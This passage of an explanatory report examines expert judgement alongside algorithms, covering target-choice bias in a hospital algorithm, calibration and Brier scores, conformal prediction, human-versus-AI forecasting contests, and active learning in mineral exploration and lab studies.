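To isolate the effect of the target, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on the same patients and changed only what each one predicted.

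| What the model predicts | Share of all costs among its top 3% of patients | Black patients in that top 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 26.7% |

Changing the model's target nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group, although the model became somewhat worse at finding high-cost patients.

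Doctors had the final say on enrolment for many patients, but they corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%. They could look at each patient's records, but a doctor who sees one patient at a time can't easily notice that a whole group's scores are too low.

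The child-protection scores have a similar weakness, because removal from home is partly the agency's own decision. If staff remove children from some kinds of family too readily, the model will learn to rate those families as risky. In Allegheny County, Stapleton and colleagues calculate that the tool alone would have sent investigators to 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of White children. Screeners using the tool investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a much smaller gap. In Grimon and Mills's trial, by contrast, teams without the score investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, and the gap largely disappeared when teams had the score. Their sample included only 170 Black children, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. A gap in investigation rates also doesn't prove bias, because the groups may differ in need.

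Mineral exploration probably has a version of this problem. Companies often drill where they expect to hit ore, so borehole records come mostly from places geologists already considered promising. A model trained on these records will have few examples from the kinds of ground geologists dismissed, and could give that ground a low score just because companies have rarely drilled there.

### Do the remedies work?

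Caers says that stating in advance what would refute a hypothesis is critical for avoiding bias, but doesn't test the idea. The closest evidence comes from medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit, compared with only two of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome beforehand. Other things changed over the same period, but registration seems to have stopped researchers from picking whichever outcome looked best. This is good evidence that committing in advance prevents false successes, but not that it leads to better hypotheses.

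The evidence for keeping several hypotheses is weaker when people weigh them themselves. Intelligence agencies teach a method in which analysts list rival explanations and score each piece of evidence against all of them. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, randomly assigned 50 analysts to use the method or not. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, the analysts skipped some of the steps, and the method may have made their judgements less consistent. Mern and colleagues' drill planner did benefit from several hypotheses in simulations, but software updated the probabilities. It may be best for geologists to list the hypotheses and for a computer to calculate their probabilities.

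The third remedy is for experts to record their own judgement before they see the algorithm's answer, so that the answer can't act as an anchor. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that recommendations of leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. But these results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the personal consequences of a decision for the judge, for instance because a judge who followed the advice is easier to defend if something goes wrong. Recording an opinion first would not remove that incentive.

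Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this remedy in *Who Goes First?*, with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. They seem to have anchored on their own first answer. The procedure therefore protects against over-reliance on bad advice but also makes good advice less useful. It is probably worth using mainly where the algorithm is unreliable, or where a company needs a record of independent judgements to measure how much its experts disagree.

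### Whether algorithms avoid bias or move it

Algorithms mostly avoid noise, and a fixed formula won't become harsher because of yesterday's case. Much of the remaining bias comes from the choice of target and the training records. That can still be an improvement, because researchers can measure a formula's bias and correct it for every patient at once, whereas retraining thousands of doctors is slow and may not work. Until someone corrects the formula, though, the same error affects every patient, while the biases of individual doctors differ and partly cancel out. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the error only because they had the algorithm's inputs, its target and the patients' later health, and companies rarely give outsiders all three.

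## Calibrated uncertainty

An expert with no bias in either direction can still misjudge how much to trust an estimate. Caers says people are bad at estimating uncertainty realistically, and thinks mining companies make the problem worse. They often treat uncertainty as a failure and assume that a geologist who admits to not knowing should have worked harder, which gives geologists a reason to sound surer than they are.

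### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

Forecasts, like the scores on a mineral map, are calibrated if the stated percentages match how often the events happen. Bickel and Kim (2008), who study rain forecasts, write this as

$$p(1 \mid f) = f \quad \text{for all } f$$

where $f$ is the forecast probability and $p(1 \mid f)$ is how often it rained after that forecast.

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the forecaster's favoured answer is right. Discrimination is the ability to tell apart cases that will turn out differently. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, and also 70% accurate, because the favoured answer, no rain, is right on 70% of days. But the forecast has no discrimination, because it is the same every day, so it is useless for deciding when to carry an umbrella.

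The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number. It is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of forecasts, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25.

Suppose two experts estimate the chance of ore at ten sites, five of which hold it. The first is accurate but overconfident, and gives each site either 100% or 0%. The second gives every site 50%, which is calibrated but vague.

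| Sites | Overconfident expert | Squared error per site | Vague expert | Squared error per site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 with ore | 100% | 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 1 without ore | 100% | 1 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 4 without ore | 0% | 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 1 with ore | 0% | 1 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Average | | 0.20 | | 0.25 |

The overconfident expert wins because being right about eight sites outweighs the two large errors. With one more mistake, the overconfident expert's score would be 0.30, and the vague expert would win despite knowing nothing about any particular site.

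The score also splits into parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{calibration error} - \text{discrimination} + \text{base uncertainty}$$

Ore turned up at 80% of the sites where the first expert said 100%, and at 20% of those where the expert said 0%. The calibration error is the squared gap of 0.2, or 0.04. Discrimination is the squared difference between each of those two rates and the overall rate of 50%, or 0.09. Base uncertainty depends only on how common ore is, and is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The score is therefore 0.04 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.20. If the expert had said 80% and 20% instead, with no new knowledge of the geology, the calibration error would disappear and the score would improve to 0.16.

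### How overconfident experts are

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, asked nearly 1,900 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners to estimate the chances that statements about world affairs were true. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

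The officials were reasonably good at telling more likely statements from less likely ones, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them would have done better by answering 50% to everything.

The officials also tended to believe whatever the question proposed. Friedman asked some to estimate the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and others to estimate the chance of the reverse. The two averages should add up to 100%, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110%. A geologist asked only whether one hypothesis is true would probably do the same, so it seems better to ask for the probabilities of several rival hypotheses at once.

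Some of the overconfidence is easy to remove. Officials who first spent about two minutes reading about their predecessors' overconfidence scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who didn't (lower is better). That is a worthwhile improvement for so little reading, but they would still have scored better by answering 50% to every question.

These were quick answers to a survey, and careful work may be better. Friedman cites an analysis of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which were underconfident if anything.

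Exploration companies often need a range for a quantity, such as the depth of an ore body, rather than a yes or no. People are usually even worse at giving ranges. When psychologists ask for ranges that are 90% certain to contain the truth, only about half of the ranges typically do. Professionals make the same mistake in their own field. When the finance researchers Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey asked American financial executives for ranges with an 80% chance of containing the stock market's return, only 36% of the ranges contained it.

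Errors in confidence compound when a plan depends on several ranges. If a team is 90% certain of each of its ranges for an ore body's depth, thickness and grade, and the three are independent, it will expect all three to hold 73% of the time. If each range actually holds 50% of the time, all three will hold only about 13% of the time.

### Why weather forecasters do better

The US National Weather Service has included percentages in its public rain forecasts since 1965, so its forecasters have had decades of practice. Murphy and Winkler's *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977) reviewed American programmes in which forecasters gave probabilities for rain and for daily high and low temperatures, and concluded that they could do so reliably. In the pair's earlier study, *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting* (1974), forecasters gave a range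 for the day's high or low and the probability that the temperature would fall inside it.

Commercial forecasts are less consistently calibrated. In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) checked 14 months of forecasts for 42 places in the United States. Forecasts for the next few days were well calibrated between 40% and 90%, but not below 30% or above 90%. The forecasts predicted rain too often, especially in the warm season. In a later paper with Floehr, Bickel and Kim blamed the company's policies and tools, including its habit of avoiding 50%, so a forecaster with the skill to be calibrated can still publish miscalibrated numbers.

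*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) explains why some professions develop reliable judgement and others don't. Kahneman had long studied the failures of intuition and Klein its successes, in people such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree but agreed on two conditions for reliable judgement. The environment has to be regular enough to contain dependable signs of what will happen, and people need to learn those signs through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

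Rain forecasting meets both conditions. Today's weather is a good guide to tomorrow's, and by tomorrow evening everyone knows whether it rained. Hurricane forecasters also learn the outcome within days. But a person can be skilled at one task and not at another. According to Kahneman and Klein, weather forecasters do better at routine temperature and rain than at hail. Likewise, a financial analyst may judge a company well without being able to tell whether its shares are cheap.

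Feedback can also be quick and misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid, and checked these hunches by feeling the patients' tongues. The doctor didn't wash between patients, so the checks infected them and made the hunches come true. Exploration has a milder version of this problem when companies drill only the ground their geologists favour.

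Experts who don't get good feedback can't rely on how sure they feel. Kahneman and Klein report that confidence often depends on the consistency of the evidence rather than its quality. Three maps made from one airborne survey will tend to agree because they contain the same readings, but a geologist who sees all three may feel much surer than one who sees only one map.

Kahneman and Klein mainly explain skill, and calibration probably also requires stating numerical probabilities often enough to check them against outcomes. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain every few days can count how often it rained. A geologist who calls a site "promising" can't make the same check, even if the drilling results arrive the next morning, because the word doesn't specify a probability.

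### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

If experts get little feedback from their work, a company can test them before relying on their estimates. This is the idea behind structured elicitation. In the best-known method, which Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology, the organisers proceed as follows:

1. They give each expert perhaps ten test questions from the expert's own field, to which the organisers know the answers. For each, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high estimate. The truth should fall below the low estimate 5% of the time and above the high one 5% of the time.
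2. They calculate how likely a perfectly calibrated expert would be to do this badly by chance.
3. They measure how narrow the ranges are, because anyone can be right by giving enormous ranges.
4. They multiply the two scores to get each expert's weight, and usually give no weight to experts whose calibration is very poor. They then use these weights to average the experts' answers to the real questions.

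Asking an expert for 90% ranges on ten questions is enough to expose gross overconfidence. A calibrated expert's ranges would contain five or fewer of the ten answers only about once in 600 tests. Mild overconfidence is harder to detect, because even a calibrated expert's ranges would contain eight or fewer of the answers about 26% of the time.

Cooke and colleagues have compared this method with a plain average in dozens of real studies. The weighted answers usually scored better, mainly because their ranges were much narrower. However, scoring the method on the same questions that set the weights makes it look better than it is. In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen retested it on questions left out of the weighting and found no reliable advantage. Later, larger tests of this kind found an advantage, but a smaller one than the original comparisons suggested. The method is probably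 worth the effort for expensive decisions, as long as the test questions resemble the real ones. For geologists, good test questions would ask about holes that a company has already drilled but whose results the geologists have not seen.

### Recalibrating a model

Prediction models can be overconfident too, but a data scientist can often correct this without changing how the models rank cases. The data scientist compares a model's scores with the outcomes of held-out cases. If only 70% of sites with a score of 0.9 contained ore, the correction changes later scores of 0.9 to 0.7.

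With few cases at each score, it is safer to fit a smooth curve through all of them. A common choice is Platt scaling:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(ax + b)}}$$

where $x$ is the model's raw score and $p$ is the corrected probability. The data scientist chooses $a$ and $b$ so that the corrected probabilities fit the held-out cases as well as possible. As long as $a$ is positive, the order of the cases stays the same, so recalibration can't help a model that has no idea which sites hold ore.

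Developers also apply statistical corrections to language models. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI forecasting system that uses them to counter the models' biases.

The same correction works for people if someone has kept a record of their forecasts. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes political experts' forecasts both as given and corrected for their usual pessimism.

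### Answer sets with a guaranteed hit rate

Conformal prediction turns a model's output into a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. For a model that identifies rock types, it works like this:

1. The data scientist holds back 99 labelled samples.
2. For each one, the data scientist records the misfit, which is one minus the score that the model gave to the true rock type.
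3. The data scientist sorts the 99 misfits and takes the 90th smallest as the cut-off.
4. For a new sample, the answer set contains every rock type whose misfit is no higher than the cut-off.

If the new sample comes from the same source as the 99, the misfit of its right answer is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and if it is, the set contains the right answer. The same steps work for ranges, with the size of the model's error as the misfit.

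This reasoning holds even if the model is poor. A poor model produces long lists or wide ranges, which at least show the geologist that its predictions are very uncertain.

The guaranteed hit rate is an average over all cases, so it can hide serious failures. Suppose 90 of every 100 patients at a hospital are healthy. A method whose prediction sets contain the right answer for every healthy patient and for none of the sick ones still has a 90% hit rate. Data scientists can prevent this by calculating a separate cut-off for each group, but they need enough labelled cases from each.

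### Models that move to a new place

At a hospital where half the patients are sick, the same method would be right only 50% of the time. The model is the same, but the guarantee doesn't apply because the new patients don't resemble the old ones.

Ordinary probabilities fail in a similar way. Suppose a hospital where 20% of patients have pneumonia uses a model whose 50% scores are calibrated, meaning half the patients with that score have pneumonia. The hospital then shares the model with a clinic where only 5% of patients have pneumonia. If sick patients look the same in both places, and healthy patients do too, a clinic patient who scores 50% has only about a 17% chance of pneumonia. The model still ranks patients just as well, so a check of its discrimination would miss the problem. A rule that sends only the model's uncertain cases to a doctor would also choose the wrong cases.

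In mineral exploration, a model's stated uncertainty can be badly wrong in a new area where it hasn't been tested, because the rocks may be different. Suppose a model predicts copper grade to within 0.4 percentage points for 90% of held-out samples in one district, and a company uses ranges of that width in the next. If the errors follow a bell curve and are twice as large there, the ranges will contain the true grade only 59% of the time. If the errors are no more scattered but the predictions are 0.4 points too high on average, the ranges will contain it about 50% of the time.

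Comparing measurements from the old and new districts may show that the rocks differ. If that is the only change, data scientists can give more weight to the old samples that resemble the new ones. But without labelled samples from the new district, they can't tell whether the link between measurements and grade has also changed. The surest remedy is to collect some labelled samples there and recalibrate the model. In a hospital this might take a few weeks, but for a deep copper deposit it means paying for drill holes.

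### What forecasting contests show

Contests between people and AI systems most directly test whether people are worse at stating probabilities. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI bots on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is far from statistically significant ($p = 0.935$), compared with 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer of 2026.

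These scores measure overall forecasting performance relative to an opponent, so they provide little information about calibration. For example, the overconfident expert with the ten sites scored 0.20, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster with less discrimination, who said 72% or 28% each time, would get the same score. Testing calibration requires grouping the forecast probabilities by size and comparing them with the outcomes.

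The spring contest, in which Metaculus also scored each type of question separately, came closest to testing ranges. The bots trailed on yes-or-no questions but led by 3.47 points on numerical ones, where forecasters spread their probability over many possible values. There were only 21 numerical questions, so this is weak evidence at best.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts were made in July 2024 by people who worked mostly alone and rarely updated them. The objection is fair, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions. The benchmark also shows participants a market price for some questions, and *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527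 forecasters scored worse than the price they saw. A good score on those questions may therefore depend heavily on the market price.

There is some direct evidence on calibration, but it concerns crowds. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions from four forecasting platforms. The crowds' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas.

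Caers's claim seems right about most experts and wrong about the best forecasters. Professional forecasters get scores on hundreds of questions, feedback that geologists lack. It is also unclear how well the AI systems' skill would carry over to geology. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) considers them equal to or better than top human forecasters on traditional questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. "If we drill here, will we hit ore?" is a conditional question, and nobody learns the answer for sites that a company does not drill.

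### Who should state the uncertainty

The probability should come from a recalibrated model when many past cases have known answers and the new cases come from the same source, as when a hospital uses a model on the kind of X-rays it was calibrated on. Kahneman and Klein set similar conditions for using an algorithm, including a body of similar cases, a reliable measure of the outcome and little chance that changing circumstances will make the algorithm obsolete.

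An expert should state the uncertainty when they have a good scored record on the same kind of question and can see evidence that the model lacks. The record matters more than seniority, and much more than how confident the expert feels.

When both a person and a model have good records, the average of their probabilities may be more accurate than either one. The system in *AIA Forecaster* did worse than prediction markets on a hard set of questions, but combining its forecasts with the markets' was more accurate than using the markets' alone. The gain is limited if both forecasters make the same mistakes. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, found that the errors of people and language models are positively correlated. If two forecasters are equally good and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging removes a quarter of the squared error,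 compared with half if the errors are independent. The averaging should follow a fixed formula, because people tend to give their own judgement too much weight.

A company exploring a new district often has neither a relevant model nor an expert whose past predictions have been scored. Its best option is probably a panel of geologists, weighted by how well each answers test questions, and it should treat the panel's percentages as rough. It can also record the predictions of the panel and any model before drilling each of the first few holes, then compare them with the results to begin learning how far to trust each.

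Even with a well-calibrated model, someone has to judge whether a new case resembles the old ones, and the expert is well suited to this. Kahneman and Klein think that experts are better at noticing an unusual situation than at telling which of their own intuitions are right. A geologist who recognises unfamiliar rock has a good reason to distrust the model's 90%, but no reliable way to replace it with another number. Since experts also tend to see too many exceptions, the company should log these warnings and check whether the model's errors were larger in the flagged cases.

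## Putting expert knowledge into a model

A geologist can warn that a finished model is being applied to unfamiliar rock. Experts can also influence the model itself by labelling examples, choosing the variables and the target, stating constraints or priors, and picking which data to collect next.

### Four routes

In *Human-AI synergy in adaptive active learning for continuous lithium carbonate crystallization optimization*, Mousavi Masouleh, Sanz and colleagues (2025) used all four routes to make battery-grade lithium carbonate from impure brine. Their apparatus circulates liquid between a cold reactor, where crude solids dissolve, and a hot one, where purer crystals form. They identified ten important variables. Testing every combination of two settings per variable would have taken 1,024 experiments, or about five years at their initial pace of four a week.

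Labelling took little time in the lithium study because there were only 80 runs. A specialist scored each one from 1 to 3 for anomalies such as sediment on the container walls. But labelling takes longer as the number of cases grows. If three radiologists each spent two minutes on every scan in a set of 10,000, they would need 1,000 hours in total.

Choosing the variables and the target is much quicker. After 16 preliminary experiments, the lithium specialists stopped trying to reduce potassium and focused on magnesium and calcium, because washing the crystals in water removes potassium cheaply. A few people could probably make a decision like this in an afternoon. But a bad choice affects every later prediction, as it did when developers trained a hospital algorithm to predict costs instead of illness.

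A constraint rules some possibilities out, while a prior only makes them less likely. The lithium specialists' constraint was that the hot reactor had to be at least 20°C warmer than the cold one. As an example of a prior, suppose a geologist expects 20% of boulder fields of a certain kind to contain nickel, as firmly as if they had seen two such cases in ten. If three of the next five fields contain nickel, the estimate rises to five in 15, or 33%. With enough data, the prior hardly matters, but data never weakens a constraint, because the excluded cases are not in the model at all. Stating a constraint may take minutes, but turning a geological story into probabilities, as the Zambian drill planner requires, takes much longer.

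Choosing which data to collect next takes expert time in every round. In the early rounds of the lithium study, the model suggested about 30 experiments at a time, and the specialists picked the ones worth running.

### How active learning works

In active learning, a model's uncertainty guides the choice of the next data:

1. A data scientist trains a model on the cases that already have labels.
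2. The model gives each unlabelled case a prediction and an uncertainty score.
3. Someone measures or labels the most uncertain cases.
4. The data scientist adds the answers, retrains the model and starts again.

Suppose a company can afford to sample two of five sites. Sites A and B are on familiar rock where ore is patchy, so sampling one doesn't help predict whether the other has ore. Sites C, D and E are on the same unfamiliar rock, and either all three have ore or none do.

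| Site | Chance of ore at the start | After finding ore at C | After finding none at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| B | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| C | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| D | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| E | 50% | 100% | 0% |

If the company samples only the sites most likely to have ore, it chooses A and B and finds ore at 1.3 sites on average (0.7 + 0.6), but it learns nothing about the other three. Active learning starts with C, because a 50% probability is the most uncertain. The result at C also shows whether D and E have ore, which leaves B as the most uncertain site, so the company samples B next. It finds ore at only 1.1 of the sampled sites on average (0.5 + 0.6), but it then knows whether four of the five sites have ore.

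A company would do better to sample C first and then the site that looks most likely to have ore, which is D if C has ore and A if it doesn't. This averages 1.35 finds. With a third sample, the average rises to 2.15, compared with 1.8 for a company that starts with the most likely sites.

The advantage depends on C's result also applying to D and E. If ore were patchy on the unfamiliar rock too, C would still score 50%, but sampling it would reveal nothing about the other sites. A useful uncertainty score therefore has to separate ignorance that more data can reduce from variation that would remain.

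He, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative Intelligence in Sequential Experiments*, do this with a neural network whose internal settings are ranges of plausible values instead of fixed numbers. They draw many versions of the network from those ranges and compare the versions' predictions:

$$\text{model uncertainty} = H(\bar p) - \overline{H(p)}$$

Here $p$ is one version's probability, and a bar means an average over all the versions. $H$ is entropy, which is 1 for a probability of 50% and falls to 0 when the answer is certain. If every version gives 50%, the model uncertainty is 1 − 1 = 0, because the versions match even though the outcome is uncertain. If half give 5% and half give 95%, the average is still 50%, but the model uncertainty is about 1 − 0.29 = 0.71, and a measurement would show which half is right.

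### KoBold's 2022 season in Quebec

KoBold Metals explored a mix of likely and uncertain sites for nickel and cobalt in northern Quebec. Goldman and House describe how the company first used machine learning to find land less than 20 kilometres from operating mines, where it acquired claims covering more than 800 square kilometres. The ground is free of snow for less than three months a year. In June 2022, six Boeing 737s took the geologists and their equipment to a remote airstrip.

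The geologists could sample only a tiny fraction of the exposed rock. Some went where the models rated nickel- and cobalt-rich rock most likely, and others went where the predictions were most uncertain. Each evening they uploaded the day's data by satellite. Data scientists around the world retrained the models, and the new predictions helped the team decide where to go next. According to Goldman and House, this shortened the learning cycle from a season to a day. They also report that the models' rates of false positives and false negatives were 80% lower than those of predictions from conventional geological maps, but they don't explain how they tested this.

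The survey also led the team to a large field of boulders. A helicopter towing a loop of wire about 30 metres across had detected unusually high conductivity there, and the geologist Lucie Mathieu recognised that the boulders were unlike most in the region.

The team then drilled its ten holes, each more than a kilometre from the last. Eight hit nickel sulphide, and one of them reached conductive rock at the predicted depth a few days before the season ended.

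Goldman and House call this hit rate "easily 10 times better than the industry average" for similarly isolated holes, which would put the average at 8% or less. Ten holes are too few to measure a hit rate precisely, but eight hits would be extremely unlikely if the true rate were 8%. The baseline is a bigger problem, because KoBold was drilling near working mines, where even an ordinary exploration team might beat the industry average. A better comparison would be holes geologists chose on the same claims without the models. All of these figures also come from the company.

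Drilling into nickel sulphide is much easier than finding a deposit worth mining, which must contain enough metal at a high enough grade to pay for a mine near the Arctic. In 2023, Goldman and House were already calling the last discovery an "ore deposit", and they expected the next season's drilling to establish its shape and size.

Drilling continued only until 2024. KoBold Metals' *Planification annuelle des travaux d'exploration* (2026), a work plan filed with the Quebec government, lists two drill rigs in 2023, a partial programme with one rig in 2024 and no work in 2025. The company had still planned to discuss possible 2025 activity in April of that year, according to Nunavik Mining Workshop's *KoBold Metals Cape Smith Belt Program Overview* (2025). For 2026, it planned geological mapping and a ground electromagnetic survey with about eight people. It left the drilling box on the form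 unticked, although there are dates in March and April beside it.

The 2022 holes have probably not led to a mineable deposit so far, because a company that had found one would normally keep drilling to measure it. But KoBold may also have preferred to spend its money in Zambia.

### Efficacy of information

KoBold designed the Quebec drilling programme with a measure called efficacy of information, which it developed with researchers at Stanford. Goldman and House describe it as a way to quantify how useful one more piece of data is. The best data are those that most reduce the uncertainty about finding a mineable deposit. A simple way to express this idea is

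$$\text{expected reduction} = U_{\text{now}} - E[U_{\text{after}}]$$

where $U$ is a measure of uncertainty, such as the variance, and $E$ is an average over the results that the hole might give.

Suppose an ore body contains either 10 or 30 million tonnes, with equal probability. The variance of its size is 100. A hole through the middle would hit ore in both cases, so it wouldn't reduce the uncertainty. A hole 300 metres to the side has an 80% chance of hitting ore if the body is large and a 20% chance if it is small. A hit would raise the probability of a large body to 80%, and a miss would lower it to 20%. The variance would be 64 either way, so the expected reduction is 36%.

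A hole that is certain to hit ore is useless for gaining information, so the hit rate is a poor measure of holes drilled for that purpose. KoBold's eight hits out of ten suggest that it drilled mostly where nickel already looked likely. This is consistent with Goldman and House's account, in which the data pointed to a conductive body in a suitable geological setting at every location.

Reducing uncertainty also has no value if it can't change a decision. If the company would build the same mine for 10 million tonnes as for 30, the second hole is a waste of money. The Zambian drill planner avoids this problem by calculating the value of information from its effect on expected profit.

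### Experts choosing from a model's suggestions

He and colleagues tested a design in which the model makes a shortlist and an expert makes the final choice. They used 14,000 peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, from a database of drug candidates. In one task, 148 of these had all three required properties, including activity against both cancer and bacteria. Each round, the model listed the 50 peptides with the most uncertain predictions and the 50 that looked most promising. An expert chose 50 from the two lists, the researchers looked up their properties in the database, and the model learned from the results. The process reached its limit of 2,500 tests after 50 rounds.

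The pair found about 74 of the 148 targets on average, compared with about 42 for the best algorithm alone. Across three such tasks, the pair found 62–76% more targets than the best algorithm. He and colleagues describe the gain as at least 100%, but the hit rates they report don't support that. In a separate comparison on the first task, the pair did about 50% better than either the expert or the algorithm alone, and the expert beat the algorithm.

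The same task shows why a search shouldn't rely on uncertainty alone. Choosing the peptides with the most uncertain predictions gave a hit rate of 1.16%, barely above the 1.02% from random selection. Choosing those with the best predicted results gave 1.29%, and combining predictions with uncertainty gave 1.69%. Each miss in this search uses up part of a small testing budget, whereas ordinary active learning aims only for an accurate model.

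How the expert and the algorithm worked together greatly affected their performance. When the researchers hid the algorithm's scores and showed the expert only the suggested peptides, performance fell by more than 40% and was only slightly better than the expert's alone. The pair did over 50% better when the algorithm made the shortlist and the expert chose from it than when they swapped roles.

The expert probably helped most by getting the model started. The model began with no labelled peptides, and targets were so rare that it had few successes to learn from. In He and colleagues' online appendix, an automated version without an expert had a hit rate of 1.39%. Training that version beforehand on 123 labelled peptides, 41 of them targets, raised its hit rate to 2.45%, about two-thirds of the way to the 2.97% reached with an expert and no such training. But finding 41 targets by random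 testing would take nearly 4,000 tests, more than the whole budget, so an expert is valuable when a project starts without data.

The appendix figures imply that the expert picked out about 95% of the targets on the lists in the first ten rounds, but only 78% in the last ten. The researchers also tried training the model to favour the kinds of peptides that experts selected. It learned faster at first but found fewer targets by the end, probably because it had learned to pass over the kinds of peptides that experts tend to miss.

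Not every expert would help this much. To simulate different levels of expertise, He and colleagues gave a volunteer who knew little about peptides the right answers for some of the candidates. With answers for 25% of them, the volunteer and the algorithm together did no better than the algorithm alone. With 75%, they found about 60% of the targets.

The main weakness of the experiment is that scientists had already studied all of these peptides, so an expert who remembered some of them would get better results than one facing new molecules. Reviewing up to 100 suggestions in each of 50 rounds could also mean 5,000 judgements, or about 83 hours at a minute each. This may cost little compared with laboratory tests, but the reported gains are measured per test and exclude the expert's time.

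The lithium study used real experiments, and its main result came from finding that the experts were wrong. After 36 experiments, the team had still not made battery-grade lithium from material with more than 200 parts per million of magnesium. The specialists suspected that their own limits on the search were the problem, so they had software explore conditions somewhat beyond the region the model had recommended. The model predicted that raising the cold reactor's temperature would leave less magnesium in the crystals. This contradicted the standard advice to keep that reactor below 60°C and at least 20°C cooler than the hot one.

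Experiments confirmed the prediction, with clear evidence after 38 runs in total. The required temperature gap fell to 2°C, and by the end of the study the process could tolerate several thousand parts per million of magnesium.

Mousavi Masouleh and colleagues then simulated what an algorithm would have done without the specialists. It found battery-grade conditions within 40 experiments in 14% of simulations with the original limits on temperature and impurities, and in 67% with the revised limits. The researchers take this as evidence for the value of human knowledge, but the revised limits already included the discovery that the algorithm was supposed to make. The original limits also came from experts, so the 14% partly reflects the harm done by a bad constraint. The researchers judged success in the simulations with a model trained on their own results, and they didn't test specialists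 working without an algorithm. The study is good evidence that experts should be ready to revise their constraints, but it can't show how much better the specialists and the algorithm did together than either would have done alone.

### Labels that experts don't trust

In both of these studies, a laboratory test could settle the answer, but in medicine the ground truth is often another expert's opinion. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, followed managers at a major American hospital as they evaluated five AI tools. All five had scored well against labels from qualified experts, but none met expectations when the hospital tried them out.

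The managers came to doubt the labels. The experts' knowledge was uncertain, and the labels didn't capture how they dealt with that uncertainty in daily practice. For example, a radiologist might compare a scan with an earlier one or ask a colleague, but a label of "cancer" or "no cancer" records only the conclusion. A tool trained on such labels learns the conclusions without the checks that made doctors willing to act on them.

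Faulty labels can even make the worse of two models look better. Suppose the labels for a yes-or-no question are right 85% of the time. One model is right 90% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to the labellers' mistakes. It agrees with the labels when both are right or both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is

$$0.90 \times 0.85 + 0.10 \times 0.15 = 0.78$$

or 78%. Another model copies the labellers perfectly, including their mistakes. It scores 100% but is right only 85% of the time. A hospital that relied on this test would buy the second model.

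The effect of disagreement on a model depends on its cause. If experts make random mistakes, a model with plenty of examples can still learn the right answer, though its confidence will be lower than it should be. If they share a misconception, the model will learn it too. If doctors at two hospitals use different definitions of a suspicious growth, the model may learn a compromise that neither hospital uses, or learn to recognise which hospital a scan came from.

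Asking more experts reduces random mistakes. If three experts are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time, though it takes three times the work. But a vote doesn't remove errors that most of the experts share. The geoscientists' most common interpretation of the artificial seismic image was wrong, and a model trained on it would have learned the wrong geological history.

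Where possible, data scientists should use labels that don't depend on opinion, such as those from a biopsy, a drill hole or the patient's later health. Otherwise, they can keep the experts' disagreement in the data, for example by recording 60% instead of "yes" when three of five radiologists see a tumour. They can also ask experts how confident they are and give hesitant answers less weight, as in one of the methods that He and colleagues used for comparison. This works only if the experts' confidence is a good guide to their accuracy, and it often isn't.

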